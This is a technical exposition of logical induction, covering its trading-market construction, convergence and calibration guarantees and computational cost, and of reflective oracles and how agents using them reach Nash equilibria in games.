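At exactly 50 cents, the sentence is false and a share is worthless, but a continuous trader cannot reliably profit from this. If it sells at 50 cents, it must also sell at very slightly lower prices, where the sentence is true and selling loses money. In the long run, the price is so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side it will fall on.

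Garrabrant and colleagues prove the same for any threshold. If the sentence for day n says that its price on day n is below 80 cents, that price approaches 80 cents as n grows. After day n, someone with enough computing power can work out whether the price was below 80 cents, and the sentence's later prices go to $0 or $1.

### Why prices settle down

Many proofs in the theory describe a trader that would profit if the prices lacked some desirable property, in which case the market would not be a logical inductor. The proof that every price converges is one example.

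Suppose that the price of φ never settles. Then there are two levels, say 45 and 55 cents, and the price falls below the lower one and rises above the higher one infinitely often. Consider a trader that never owns more than one share. It starts buying when the price drops below 47.5 cents and owns a whole share by 45 cents. It starts selling when the price rises above 52.5 cents and has sold everything by 55 cents. Because it trades gradually, its orders vary continuously with the price.

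Each time the price swings from below 45 to above 55, the trader gains at least 5 cents. It can never be more than 50 cents down, because it never owns more than one share. It also runs in polynomial time, since it only has to track how much it owns. If the swings never stopped, the trader would gain without limit at bounded risk, which the criterion forbids, so the price must converge.

The proof needs the limit of one share. A trader that bought 10 shares, sold them, then bought 100, then 1,000, would profit every time. But the amount it could lose would grow without bound, so by definition it would not count as exploiting the market.

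The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, because a similar trader could exploit any violation. If the price of a theorem settled at 90 cents, for instance, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day, gaining 10 cents on each. The limiting price of every theorem is therefore $1.

### What a logical inductor learns

An agent has to act on a particular day, so prices that are right only in the limit are of little use to it. Even a program that gives every sentence a probability of 0 until it finds a proof, and 1 afterwards, is eventually right about every theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues emphasize guarantees about the price of the nth sentence in a sequence on day n, which may be long before a proof is available.

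A logical inductor can learn a pattern of theorems before it has proofs of them. If an efficient program writes out a sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on, then P_n(φ_n) approaches 1, however long the proofs are. For example, imagine a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms cannot prove this in general. For each n, the sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, but the only way to prove it may be to run the program, which takes longer and longer as n grows. For large enough n, a logical inductor gives this sentence a high probability on day n, before anyone could have finished running the program.

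Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced many results without proofs. Once Hardy had checked enough of them, he had good reason to believe the next one before checking it.

A designer would probably want this guarantee most. An agent about to run some software usually can't try it first, so it has to rely on what similar software has done. Under the theorem, the prices will come to reflect any efficiently describable pattern in the results.

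A logical inductor learns to give related sentences consistent probabilities, even when nobody can predict which of them are true. If a program has three possible outputs, and a separate sentence states each one, the probabilities of those sentences come to add up to about 1. This also holds for more complicated constraints, so if exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven probabilities come to add up to about 3. An agent comparing several possible outcomes of a plan needs this consistency, because otherwise it may count the same possibility twice.

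A logical inductor learns to assign sensible odds to facts it can't predict. Consider a sequence of sentences of the form "this digit of pi is a 7", about digits too far out for anyone to compute in time. Suppose the frequency of true sentences is 10% in every subsequence a trader could pick out, so that no efficient method can find sentences more likely to be true than the rest. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10% as n grows. Mathematicians believe the digits of pi meet a condition like this, but nobody has proved it.

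A reasoner is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 80% are true. A logical inductor has a similar property for a sequence of sentences that the axioms can prove or disprove. Among the sentences whose price was close to 80% on the day assigned to them, if the fraction that are true converges, it converges to a value close to 80%.

The fraction of sentences that turn out to be true may never settle, even if the prices are reasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a block are either all true or all false, depending on whether some distant digit of pi is even. The right probability for each sentence is 50%. But the latest block always contains about 90% of the sentences so far, so at the end of a true block, at least about 90% of all the sentences will have been true, and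 prices of 50% will look badly wrong.

Feedback removes this problem. If a polynomial-time program can find out how each earlier case turned out before the next price is due, the average error approaches zero. A designer would want this version, because it describes an agent that repeatedly makes the same kind of prediction and sees the results. Calibration alone is a weak property, because a reasoner could achieve it by giving 80% to some claims it was sure of, to offset others it had overrated. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger property, that no efficient method can pick out a group of sentences on which the prices are predictably too high or too low, provided the frequency of truth in that group converges.

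An agent also has to learn from its sensors. One can represent the readings by adding sentences to the language that the axioms don't constrain, such as "the first sensor reading is a 1". The limiting prices of a logical inductor give every possible string of readings at least a fixed fraction of the weight that Solomonoff induction gives it. Conditioning a logical inductor on a new sentence produces another logical inductor, with that sentence added to the axioms, so all the other guarantees still hold after the agent has learned something. Early conditional probabilities can be nonsense, though. Before the prices reflect the meaning of "and", the usual formula could give a conditional probability of 1,200%, so the definition caps it at 100%.

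### Claims that no proof settles

Some of the most important safety questions are about whether a program will ever do X. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the simplest case, where X is stopping. Suppose again that an efficient program generates a sequence of programs. If they all stop, the price of "program n stops" on day n approaches 1. If they all provably run forever, it approaches 0.

The hard case is a program that runs forever although the axioms cannot prove that it does. The probability that a logical inductor gives to "it stops at some point" does not approach 0, because the axioms leave that possibility open. But the probability of "it stops within f(n) steps" does approach 0 as n grows, for any computable function f, however fast f grows. This may be enough for an agent that only cares about the next trillion years.

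Some doubt remains because no computable method can have probabilities that are consistent in the limit and also become certain of every general claim after seeing that enough individual cases are true.

### Beliefs about itself and its future

A program computes the prices, so sentences in the language can refer to them. A logical inductor therefore assigns probabilities to claims about its own probabilities. If the price of φ_n on day n is between 60% and 70%, and not too close to either end, then the price that day of the sentence "the price of φ_n on day n is between 60% and 70%" approaches 1 as n grows. If the price of φ_n is clearly outside that range, the price of the sentence approaches 0.

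A logical inductor also relies on its future probabilities. Its current probability for φ_n approaches the average of what it expects its probability to be at a chosen later date. So it will not go on giving a claim a low probability today while expecting to give it a high one tomorrow. A related theorem says roughly that

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) is above p) is at least about p.

For example, a logical inductor might give φ a probability of 20% today, but its current probability for φ is about 95% or higher conditional on it later giving φ more than 95%.

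The exact theorem has to account for self-referring sentences. Let φ be "φ's price next week will be below 50 cents". If next week's price is exactly 50 cents, φ is false, so its probability on that assumption should be 0, not 50%. The theorem therefore uses a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one, for the same reason that traders' orders must be continuous.

Self-trust matters for agents because an agent that expects to think more should be willing to defer to its later conclusions. Otherwise it might have a reason to commit now and prevent its later self from changing course. Logical induction provides a probabilistic version of the self-trust that formal logic cannot fully allow. But the theorem is about later prices in the same market and does not cover a successor that works in some other way. The successor problem that interested MIRI was partly about such cases.

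### What the guarantees leave out

An agent usually has one particular question to answer, while the guarantees are about infinite sequences of questions. Every question belongs to many sequences. For example, "The program outputs 17 on input 32" belongs to the sequence about whether the program outputs 17 on each input, and also to the sequence about which number it outputs on input 32. Each sequence has some influence on the question's price. But the theorems do not guarantee a good price for any single question on any single day, or give a date by which prices will be good. The guarantees are therefore much more useful to an agent that makes many small decisions of the same kind than to one that has to make a single irreversible decision.

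The algorithm also cannot focus on the question that matters for a decision, a limitation that Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge. A designer would have to add this ability, along with a method for choosing actions.

The algorithm does worse on transparency. If a logical inductor gives a sentence a probability of 52%, the exact reason is that the traders' orders cancel out at that price. But the traders are whatever programs are on the list, and those that have made money have the most influence. To learn why those traders buy or sell the sentence, a designer would have to understand their programs one by one. In Jessica Taylor's terms, the market does the top-level reasoning and the traders do the subsystem reasoning. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the theory, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede that the way a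 logical inductor updates its beliefs is "not very transparent", and leave open whether there is a more principled way to understand the individual steps.

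## What logical induction costs to run

The logical induction algorithm is computable. Its prices are fractions and each of its searches ends, so a program can work out the exact prices for any day. The limiting prices are only limit-computable, so there is no general way to tell how close a given day's price is to its limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the logical induction algorithm's runtime as "abysmal" but give no figure. They chose definitions that make the theorems clear rather than the program fast, so the runtime depends on details the definitions leave open, such as the order in which the program lists traders and fractions.

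### Where the computation goes

Useful traders can need very little computation. The trader that corrects the price of a proved theorem needs about log n steps to write its order on day n. Another trader, which exploits a market that becomes certain an unrefuted sentence is false, needs about n³ log n steps, or roughly ten billion on day 1,000, which a laptop can do in seconds. The heavy computation is in the rest of the algorithm.

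On day n, TradingFirm must run each of the first n programs on its list until the program stops or reaches its time limit, although most of them do nothing useful. If entry 20 pairs a program that never stops with the limit n¹⁰⁰, TradingFirm runs it for 20¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10¹³⁰, on day 20. Listing small polynomials first would delay this problem, but every polynomial is somewhere on the list, so the algorithm's running time eventually exceeds any fixed polynomial.

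The order of the list also determines when a good trader can start. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits (about a dozen characters of text), so if the list goes through programs by length, a 100-bit trader can't start until around day 10³⁰. A designer could put promising traders near the front, and the theorems would still hold. Most of the practical performance would then depend on which traders the designer chose, and the theorems don't show how to choose them.

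Budgeter has to find the most that a trader could lose in any plausible world. For 100 sentences with no proved connection between them, there are 2¹⁰⁰ worlds, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Checking them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. If the trader holds shares only in these sentences, a program can instead add up the worst loss on each one. This shortcut fails when some of the sentences are compounds of others. A trader that sells one share of a long compound sentence can lose money only if some plausible world makes the sentence true. Finding out whether such a world exists is the satisfiability problem, and nobody knows a method for it that is efficient in every case.

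Budgeter also can't reduce this work to a single number, because the loss depends on today's prices, which MarketMaker has not set yet. In the published construction, Budgeter outputs a formula that accounts for every plausible world, and MarketMaker evaluates that formula for each list of prices it tries.

If the firm trades in ten sentences and MarketMaker searches only whole-cent prices, there are 101¹⁰ possible lists of prices, or about 10²⁰. Checking each list against the 2¹⁰ ways of labelling the sentences true or false takes about 10²³ checks. At a billion checks per second, MarketMaker would need more than three million years to set the prices for one day.

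A grid of whole-cent prices also soon becomes too coarse. MarketMaker has to keep the firm's gain on day n below 2^(−n) dollars, so in the earlier example with two traders, the margin for error around the right price halves every day. With ten sentences, halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of points by about a thousand.

A designer could avoid this last problem because the proof only requires the firm's total gain to stay finite. MarketMaker could allow a gain of 1/n² dollars on day n instead of 2^(−n). The firm could then gain up to about $1.65 in total instead of $1, and the market would still be a logical inductor. On day 1,000, the permitted gain would be a millionth of a dollar instead of about 10^(−301) dollars.

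### Finding the prices is hard in general

There are better ways to find a fixed point than trying every list of prices, and some often work well. But computer scientists have good reason to doubt that any method is efficient in every case. Christos Papadimitriou's *On the Complexity of the Parity Argument and Other Inefficient Proofs of Existence* (1994) gave the standard account and defined a class of problems called PPAD.

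The typical PPAD problem involves an enormous network of one-way paths, where each junction has at most one path in and one path out. You start at a junction with a path out but none in. The network is finite and the route can't loop back on itself, so it must end somewhere. But walking to the end may take an astronomical number of steps, and nobody knows a reliable shortcut.

Papadimitriou proved that approximating the fixed points that Brouwer's theorem guarantees is as hard as any problem in PPAD. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou later proved the same for finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game where no player gains by changing only their own. Most theorists doubt that these problems have efficient algorithms, but nobody has proved that they don't.

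MarketMaker's task is at least as hard as the general problem. Let f be any rule, written in the formulas that traders may use, that turns a list of prices into another list with every price between 25 and 75 cents. A trader can order, for each sentence,

number of shares = price given by f − current price,

where a negative number means selling. If the trader buys a sentence, its price must be below 75 cents, so the trader gains at least 25 cents a share if the sentence is true. If the trader sells, the price must be above 25 cents, so it gains at least 25 cents a share if the sentence is false. MarketMaker has to keep the gain below 2^(−n) dollars in every world, so every order must be smaller than 4 × 2^(−n) shares. The current prices are then almost the same as the prices given by f, which makes them an approximate fixed point of f. A MarketMaker that was fast for every trader would therefore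 solve Papadimitriou's problem efficiently.

By this argument, some traders would make the search hard. But the firm's order combines many traders' orders, and suitable prices for it may usually be easy to find. A designer who wants a guarantee still needs the search to succeed almost every day. If a shortcut let the firm gain a cent on infinitely many days, with no losses on the others, the firm's gains would grow without limit and the proof would fail.

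### Why a logical inductor must be slower than its traders

No logical inductor can run in polynomial time, however well it is engineered. Suppose a market could compute its prices in polynomial time, and consider the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents". A trader could run the same computation before placing its order, and so learn both the exact price and whether the sentence is true. It would buy below 50 cents and sell otherwise, gaining at least 50 cents each time. The order satisfies the continuity rule because it is a fixed number of shares, calculated in advance. By waiting for the deductive process to settle each bet before making the next, the trader would gain without limit at bounded risk.

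The algorithm must therefore do more computation than any of the traders it guards against, and reducing that computation means guarding against weaker traders. The post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* calls the choice of polynomial time "rather arbitrary". By its theorem, looking at an ordinary logical inductor only on certain widely spaced days gives a market that even exponential-time traders cannot exploit. So the strength of the guarantee depends partly on how much computation one counts as a day.

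### No timetable for becoming confident

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable bound on how long a logical inductor takes to become confident in a theorem can hold for every theorem. This matters to a designer who might accept a slow algorithm if they could predict how long it would take.

Suppose that a program could compute a function f(φ, ε) with the following property: if φ is a theorem, its price is above 1 − ε on every day after day f(φ, ε). You could use f to find out whether any sentence φ is a theorem, by running two searches side by side:

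- The proof search looks for a proof of φ.
- The price search looks for a margin ε and a day later than f(φ, ε) on which the price of φ is 1 − ε or less.

If φ is a theorem, f guarantees that the price search never succeeds, and the proof search eventually finds a proof. If φ is not a theorem, the proof search finds nothing, but the price of φ settles below $1, so the price search eventually succeeds. Running both searches would therefore always reveal whether φ is a theorem. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for every sentence, so no program can compute f.

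The argument depends on the price of an unprovable sentence settling below $1. Suppose it approached $1. A trader could sell one share at 50 cents or more, another at 75 cents or more, another at 87.5 cents or more, and so on. It would risk at most 50 cents on the first share, 25 on the second and 12.5 on the third, and no more than $1 in total however many shares it sold. Because the sentence is unprovable, there is always a plausible world in which it is false and the trader keeps all the money. The trader's possible gains would be unlimited while its possible losses were limited, which the criterion forbids.

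The lack of a timetable comes more from mathematics than from a defect in logical induction. A program that waits for proofs has no timetable either, because no computable function of a theorem's length limits how long its shortest proof may be. The result does not rule out timetables for narrower classes of questions, such as claims that have a proof of at most a million characters, and these would be more useful to an agent.

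The published algorithm yields a timetable of this kind, but an extremely weak one. Suppose the trader in place 20 on the list waits until the deductive process has proved a certain theorem, then buys one share a day. It risks nothing, so a budget of $1 is enough. The limits on the firm's gains and losses allow this copy of the trader to gain at most 3 × 2²¹ dollars, or about $6.3 million. If the theorem's price stayed at 90 cents, the trader would gain 10 cents a day, so the proof allows the price to stay there for about 63 million days. For a trader in place 100, the figure is around 10³² days. These are worst cases, because other traders would have to keep losing money to hold the price down, but this argument doesn't guarantee anything faster.

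We should also expect slow learning because the algorithm starts with so little information. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if the basic sentences of arithmetic were replaced with arbitrary numbers, so that the deductive process only reported statements like "#92305 or #19666 is true", the algorithm would still develop accurate beliefs about arithmetic. But it would have to learn every connection between sentences from these reports, except those that follow from "and", "or" and "not". They acknowledge that it finds its theories by "sheer brute force", going through every polynomial-time method of detecting patterns.

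Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, raise the related objection that logical induction does not use the structure of sentences containing "for every" or "there exists". For instance, it has no built-in link between the claim that a particular number has some property and the claim that a number with that property exists.

### A criterion that guarantees nothing by any date

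The logical induction criterion sets no timetable, and the weak one above applies only to one particular algorithm. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. One could take a logical inductor, set the price of every sentence to 50 cents for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days, and still have a logical inductor.

The proof converts a trader that exploits the original market into one that exploits the altered market. The original trader may not work unchanged, because its orders can depend on the old prices. For example, the number of shares it buys each day might equal the price of φ on day 1, which may have changed. But only finitely many days have changed, so the new trader's program can include the original prices for those days. The new trader then places the same orders as the old one on every later day. Their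 total gains differ only by a fixed amount from the altered days, so if the old trader's gains are unbounded, the new one's are too.

Nobody can therefore tell from a program's record whether it is a logical inductor. It could set absurd prices for a thousand years and still meet the criterion, or set excellent prices for that long and not meet it. Only a mathematical proof about the program can settle the question, and even that would not show how the program will perform in any period when people might use it.

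The theorem also lets designers take the early prices from another source, such as a trained neural network, without losing any long-run guarantee. Those early prices would be only as reliable as their source.

### The comparison with Solomonoff induction

Garrabrant and colleagues say they did not intend logical inductors for practical use. They compare logical induction to Solomonoff induction rather than to efficient methods such as belief propagation, which calculates probabilities in a network of related variables. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, but its basic recipe of consulting many experts, rewarding the accurate ones and penalising complexity is common in statistics and machine learning.

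Researchers hope logical induction will supply a similar recipe for reasoning about logical facts. Its distinctive feature is that its experts, called traders, don't have to predict anything. If φ and "not not φ" have different prices, a trader can profit from the difference without knowing what φ means. Each trader can therefore correct one kind of inconsistency, and the market combines their corrections.

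The comparison is a fair reply to the complaint about running time but a less convincing one to the complaint about dates. If a program of L bits generates the data without any randomness, Solomonoff induction makes at most a small multiple of L mistakes over all time, so a theorist who uses it as an ideal knows how quickly an ideal predictor would learn. The logical induction criterion provides no such bound, so it cannot be used to judge how well a practical program has done after a given amount of work.

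Recent work on Solomonoff induction gives some idea of what an efficient version would require. In *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima construct an algorithm that extrapolates data from any unknown random program that runs in time t, and the algorithm itself runs in time polynomial in t. But they have to assume an efficient way to compute a string's time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the string within a given number of steps.

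This assumption is probably false, because it would undermine much of modern cryptography. Cryptographic generators stretch a short secret key into a long string that looks random. A short program can print such a string, but almost no truly random string has a short program, so anyone who could compute the length of the shortest program could tell the two apart. Hirahara and Nanashima's result is about predicting data, so it doesn't provide a faster logical inductor. But it suggests that efficiently predicting every efficiently generated pattern may be infeasible, even without the complications of logic.

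Garrabrant and colleagues also hope that designers can relate practical shortcuts to logical induction, as Diederik Kingma and Max Welling related a neural-network method to Bayesian inference in 2013. Kingma and Welling's method maximises a lower bound on the exact Bayesian quantity, so its users know in which direction it errs. The approximation test requires this kind of relationship, and Garrabrant and colleagues do not have one for any shortcut to logical induction.

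### Weaker traders and simpler bets

The most direct way to reduce the computation is to limit the traders' running time more strictly. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of linear-time traders, whose running time is at most a fixed multiple of n. TradingFirm would then never have to run a program for n¹⁰⁰ steps.

The market would detect fewer patterns, but some of the original proofs would still work, since the trader that corrects the price of a proved theorem needs only about log n steps. Others would need new arguments, because they use traders that take about n³ log n steps. The change would also leave Budgeter's enumeration of worlds and MarketMaker's search in place, because even traders that run in few steps can buy and sell a hundred sentences.

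*Oracle Induction Proofs* presents a version of the theory that replaces the polynomial-time limit on traders with an explicit limit the designer can choose, so the traders' share of the computation is definite. But this version also relies on an oracle, so its running time on a real computer remains unknown.

Another option, which Garrabrant and colleagues suggest, is to simplify the bets by restricting traders to orders that are piecewise linear in the prices, meaning that their graphs consist of straight segments. Traders could then no longer multiply one price by another. Budgeter would also need a new design, because it scales each order by a factor that depends on the prices, so a piecewise linear order would not stay piecewise linear. Even then, the prices might be no easier to find, because finding fixed points of piecewise linear functions is, in general, as hard as any problem in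 PPAD.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh avoid the hard search by restricting traders more tightly. A trader's order for a sentence can depend only on that sentence's price, and it can never increase as the price rises. One can therefore find each price separately by repeatedly halving an interval. Twenty halvings give a price to within a millionth of a dollar, so ten sentences take about 200 steps instead of 10²⁰ trials. Their market also doesn't enumerate worlds, because traders can spend only the cash they have and sell only the shares they own.

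In this simpler market, traders lose some ways of correcting prices. A trader that compares the prices of related sentences has to estimate the other prices itself. Suppose exactly one of three sentences is true, and together they cost 60 cents. A trader that buys all three cannot lose, and Budgeter would eventually account for this. In the simpler market, the trader has to wait for a payout before it can use that money again, and for some sentences the payout may never come.

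The guarantees are weaker too. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that prices converge, and that a sentence's price approaches $1 if a program can always win a certain game by defending the sentence against an attacker. They have no theorem about sentences for which neither the defender nor the attacker has a winning program. They also have no theorem about learning a pattern before the proofs arrive, which is the guarantee an agent would need most. They don't give a time by which any price will be accurate.

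As a more experimental approach, Garrabrant and colleagues suggested choosing a narrow subject, writing a collection of very fast traders for it, and using a standard method such as gradient descent, which improves a solution by many small adjustments, to find prices at which the traders almost stop trading. Such a program could be fast because it would not have to run every possible trader or search every list of prices, but they left open whether it would learn logical patterns well. The proof that no trader can exploit the market would not apply to it, because that proof depends on including every efficient trader and finding sufficiently accurate prices every day.

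## How reflective oracles work and how far they can be computed

A reflective oracle is a device that programs can query to predict one another. Fallenstein and colleagues avoided the contradiction in Matching Pennies by letting the oracle answer some questions at random.

According to Taylor (posting as jessicata, 2015, *Forum Digest*), the idea of reflective oracles developed after Fallenstein first tried to let agents predict each other through a logical language that could describe its own truths, and Christiano suggested using Turing machines instead.

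### What the oracle answers

The programs in this theory are Turing machines that can also toss a coin with any fractional chance of heads, such as 1/3, and consult the oracle O. A *query* is a pair (M, p), where M is one of these programs, certain to stop and print either 0 or 1, and p is a fraction between 0 and 1. It stands for the question of whether M prints 1 with probability above p, which O answers with 1 for yes or 0 for no.

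An oracle is *reflective* if it meets two conditions for every query:

- If M prints 1 with probability above p, O always answers 1.
- If M prints 1 with probability below p, O always answers 0.

If the probability is exactly p, O may give either answer or pick one at random, with any odds. The definition is circular because M's behaviour can depend on O's answers, perhaps even on its answer to this query. Each query is answered independently, so a program that makes the same borderline query twice may get different answers.

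A program can find out how another program M behaves by querying the oracle instead of running M. The first query tests whether M prints 1 with probability above 1/2, the second tests 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Twenty queries narrow the probability to within a millionth. Using queries avoids the infinite regress in which two programs each run a copy of the other.

The hard case is a program M that queries the oracle about itself and does the opposite of what the answer indicates. (By a theorem of Stephen Kleene, a program can contain a description of itself.) M makes the query (M, 1/2), then prints 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that M prints 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, which would make 1 − q equal to 0. If 1 − q were below 1/2, the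 oracle would have to answer 0 every time, which would make 1 − q equal to 1. The only consistent value is q = 1/2. M then prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where the oracle may randomise. If the query were (M, 0.3), the same reasoning would give q = 0.7.

Fallenstein and colleagues also extend the definition to programs that may never stop. Suppose a program prints 1 with probability 50%, prints 0 with probability 20%, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle may divide the remaining 30% between the two outputs in any way, so it answers as if the program printed 1 with some probability between 50% and 80%. Its answers therefore do not show whether a program stops.

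### Why a reflective oracle exists

The existence proof imagines an infinite table. It has an entry for every query, which is the probability that the oracle answers 1, and an entry for every program, which is the probability that the program prints 1. A rule revises the whole table at once:

- If a program is about to toss a coin with a 1/3 chance of heads, its new entry is 1/3 of the entry for the program as it would be after heads, plus 2/3 of the entry for the program as it would be after tails.
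- If a program is about to consult the oracle, the rule works in the same way, with the table's entry for that query in place of 1/3.
- A program that stops after printing 1 gets the entry 1, and a program that stops after printing 0 gets the entry 0.
- The new entry for the query (M, p) is 1 if M's entry is above p and 0 if it is below p. If they are equal, the new entry can be any number from 0 to 1.

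A table that the rule can leave unchanged describes a reflective oracle. A query's entry jumps from 0 to 1 as M's entry passes p, so Brouwer's theorem, which guarantees that the prices in logical induction exist, does not apply. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies to rules that permit a whole range of values at such a jump, and Ky Fan extended it in 1952 to spaces large enough for an infinite table.

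The self-contradicting program shows why the range matters. If the oracle's current entry q is below 1/2, M mostly prints 1 and the new entry is 1. If q is above 1/2, the new entry is 0. A graph of new entries against old ones therefore has two flat lines, neither of which meets the diagonal where old and new are equal. Allowing any value at q = 1/2 joins the lines with a vertical segment, which crosses the diagonal at 1/2.

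Reflective oracles therefore exist, but the proof gives no way to find the table. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the proof uses the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians make infinitely many selections without a rule for making them.

### Choosing an action with one query

An agent with two possible actions, 0 and 1, can find the better one with a single query. Let u(0) and u(1) be the average payoffs from the two actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Fallenstein and colleagues define a test program E that simulates the agent's surroundings and prints 1 with probability

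(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2.

The probability that E prints 1 is above 1/2 if action 1 is better and below 1/2 if action 0 is better. The agent poses the query (E, 1/2) and takes the action that matches the answer. For example, suppose action 0 earns $20, worth 1 on the agent's scale, and action 1 earns $15, worth 0.75. E prints 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20.

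The environment that E simulates may contain other agents of the same kind. The simulation still ends, because each of those agents makes only one query and then stops. The agent doesn't need a list of the others, because they are part of the program that describes its world.

Suppose two such agents each show one side of a coin. Player 1 gets 3 if both coins show heads, 1 if both show tails, and nothing otherwise. Player 2 gets 1 if the coins differ and nothing if they match. Let a be the probability that player 1 shows heads, and b the probability that player 2 does.

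Player 1 expects 3b from heads and 1 − b from tails. With its payoffs divided by 3 to fit the scale, and heads as action 1, its test program prints 1 with probability

(b − (1 − b)/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3 + 2b/3,

which is above 1/2 when b is above 1/4. Player 2 expects 1 − a from heads and a from tails, so its test program prints 1 with probability 1 − a, which is above 1/2 when a is below 1/2.

If b were above 1/4, player 1 would always show heads, so player 2 would always show tails and b would be 0. If b were below 1/4, player 1 would always show tails, so player 2 would always show heads and b would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so b is exactly 1/4. Player 2 can show heads a quarter of the time only if the oracle randomises its answer to player 2's query, which requires a to be exactly 1/2.

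So player 1 shows heads half the time and player 2 a quarter of the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Player 1's average payoff is 3/4 whichever side it shows, and player 2's is 1/2, so neither has a reason to randomise, and all the randomness comes from the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, for any number of players, the agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their queries consistently.

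### Separately built agents need the same oracle

Many games have several equilibria. Suppose two robots walk towards each other along a corridor. Each keeps to its own left or its own right, and each gets 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they collide. If robot 2 goes right with probability b, robot 1's test program prints 1 with probability b, so robot 1 goes right when b is above 1/2 and left when b is below 1/2. The same holds for robot 2. In equilibrium, the robots could both go right, both go left, or both toss fair coins, in which case they collide half the time.

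Fallenstein and colleagues proved that every equilibrium of a game has a reflective oracle that produces it. Suppose two robots must pass each other. One firm built robot 1 with an oracle that picks "right", and another firm built robot 2 with an oracle that picks "left". Robot 1 predicts robot 2 by assuming that both consult the same oracle. Each robot acts correctly according to its own oracle, but they collide every time.

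Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption that agents share an oracle critical and find it hard to justify. They think it is more reasonable for an agent predicting its own behaviour, and speculate that it might hold for members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption also causes no problem for an agent alone in a world without oracles, because the agent can predict ordinary computable worlds.

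Classical game theory also does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach. With reflective oracles, the oracle determines it. If all AI developers agreed on one oracle, they would be agreeing in advance on an equilibrium for every game, including games in which they would each prefer a different one.

### Beliefs that leave room for the other players

In the coin game, each agent's test program contained the other agent's code. Agents without each other's code have to learn how the others behave, so they face Kalai and Lehrer's problem of finding beliefs with a grain of truth. A *Bayesian* player starts with a probability for each strategy in some class, updates these probabilities as it watches the others, and makes the move with the highest expected payoff. The problem is to find a class that includes the strategies such players themselves follow.

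Leike and colleagues give a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Every strategy in their class cooperates until a set round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever probabilities a player gives to these strategies, its best reply is also in the class. Adding tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, puts the best reply outside the class. A Bayesian player usually needs more computing power than the players it is learning about, so the best reply tends to fall outside larger classes too.

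Wyeth and colleagues consider the class of all strategies that programs can carry out using one fixed reflective oracle. This class contains every computable strategy, and it also contains the best replies, because comparing two actions takes one oracle query. Ties between actions are an obstacle to computing AIXI's choices, but they cause no problem here because either answer is correct.

A player's beliefs are a weighted mixture of every strategy in the class, and this mixture has to be in the class too. The mixture of all ordinary computable strategies is not computable, because no program can list exactly those programs that always stop. With a reflective oracle, the list can include every program, because the oracle supplies an output for any that runs forever. The program for the mixture also needs the probabilities it gave earlier, which it gets by querying the oracle about its own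 output.

Suppose Bayesian players with these beliefs repeat a known game, and each player can see every move. Wyeth and colleagues prove that, for any small number ε, the players from some point on behave almost as in an equilibrium where none could gain more than ε by switching strategy. In Matching Pennies, players who care mostly about the current round end up choosing heads or tails with roughly equal probability. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

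The 2016 paper presented this result as an immediate consequence of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of that paper's three authors, point out that it gave no proof and never constructed the class of strategies. It also claimed that every player must know that the others are Bayesian, which turns out to be unnecessary. The 2025 paper constructs the class and allows any finite number of actions.

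Some earlier theorems seemed to rule out such a result. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that players of this kind almost never converge if their payoffs include a small random amount. A rational player of Matching Pennies randomises only when both sides look exactly equally good, and the random amount breaks the tie. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this because their setting does not allow payoffs with arbitrary random digits. The oracle's freedom in answering questions about programs that never stop also lets it adjust the players' beliefs until the two sides tie exactly. This reliance on exact ties suggests that the result would not carry over directly to a rounded-off oracle.

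### When the players do not know the game

Bayesian players can fail if they also have to learn what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues give an example in which player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins when the coins match, which happens in two rounds out of three. Player 1 could win every round by always showing heads, and player 2 could win every round by showing the opposite of player 1's pattern. But each player starts out nearly certain that if it departs from its routine, it will never get anything again. Neither tries it, so neither learns that this belief is false, although each gives some probability to the truth.

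Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, makes players explore. Each player picks a hypothesis about its surroundings at random, with probabilities that match its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Eventually player 2 will act on the hypothesis that it is safe to show tails.

Leike and colleagues prove that if all the players use Thompson sampling over everything a program with the oracle could simulate, then for any small ε the probability that a given player is within ε of its best possible reply approaches 1 as play continues. This holds for every computable game, even if the players don't know at the start that other players exist. The guarantee covers only situations that arise in play, because players can't learn about parts of the game they never reach.

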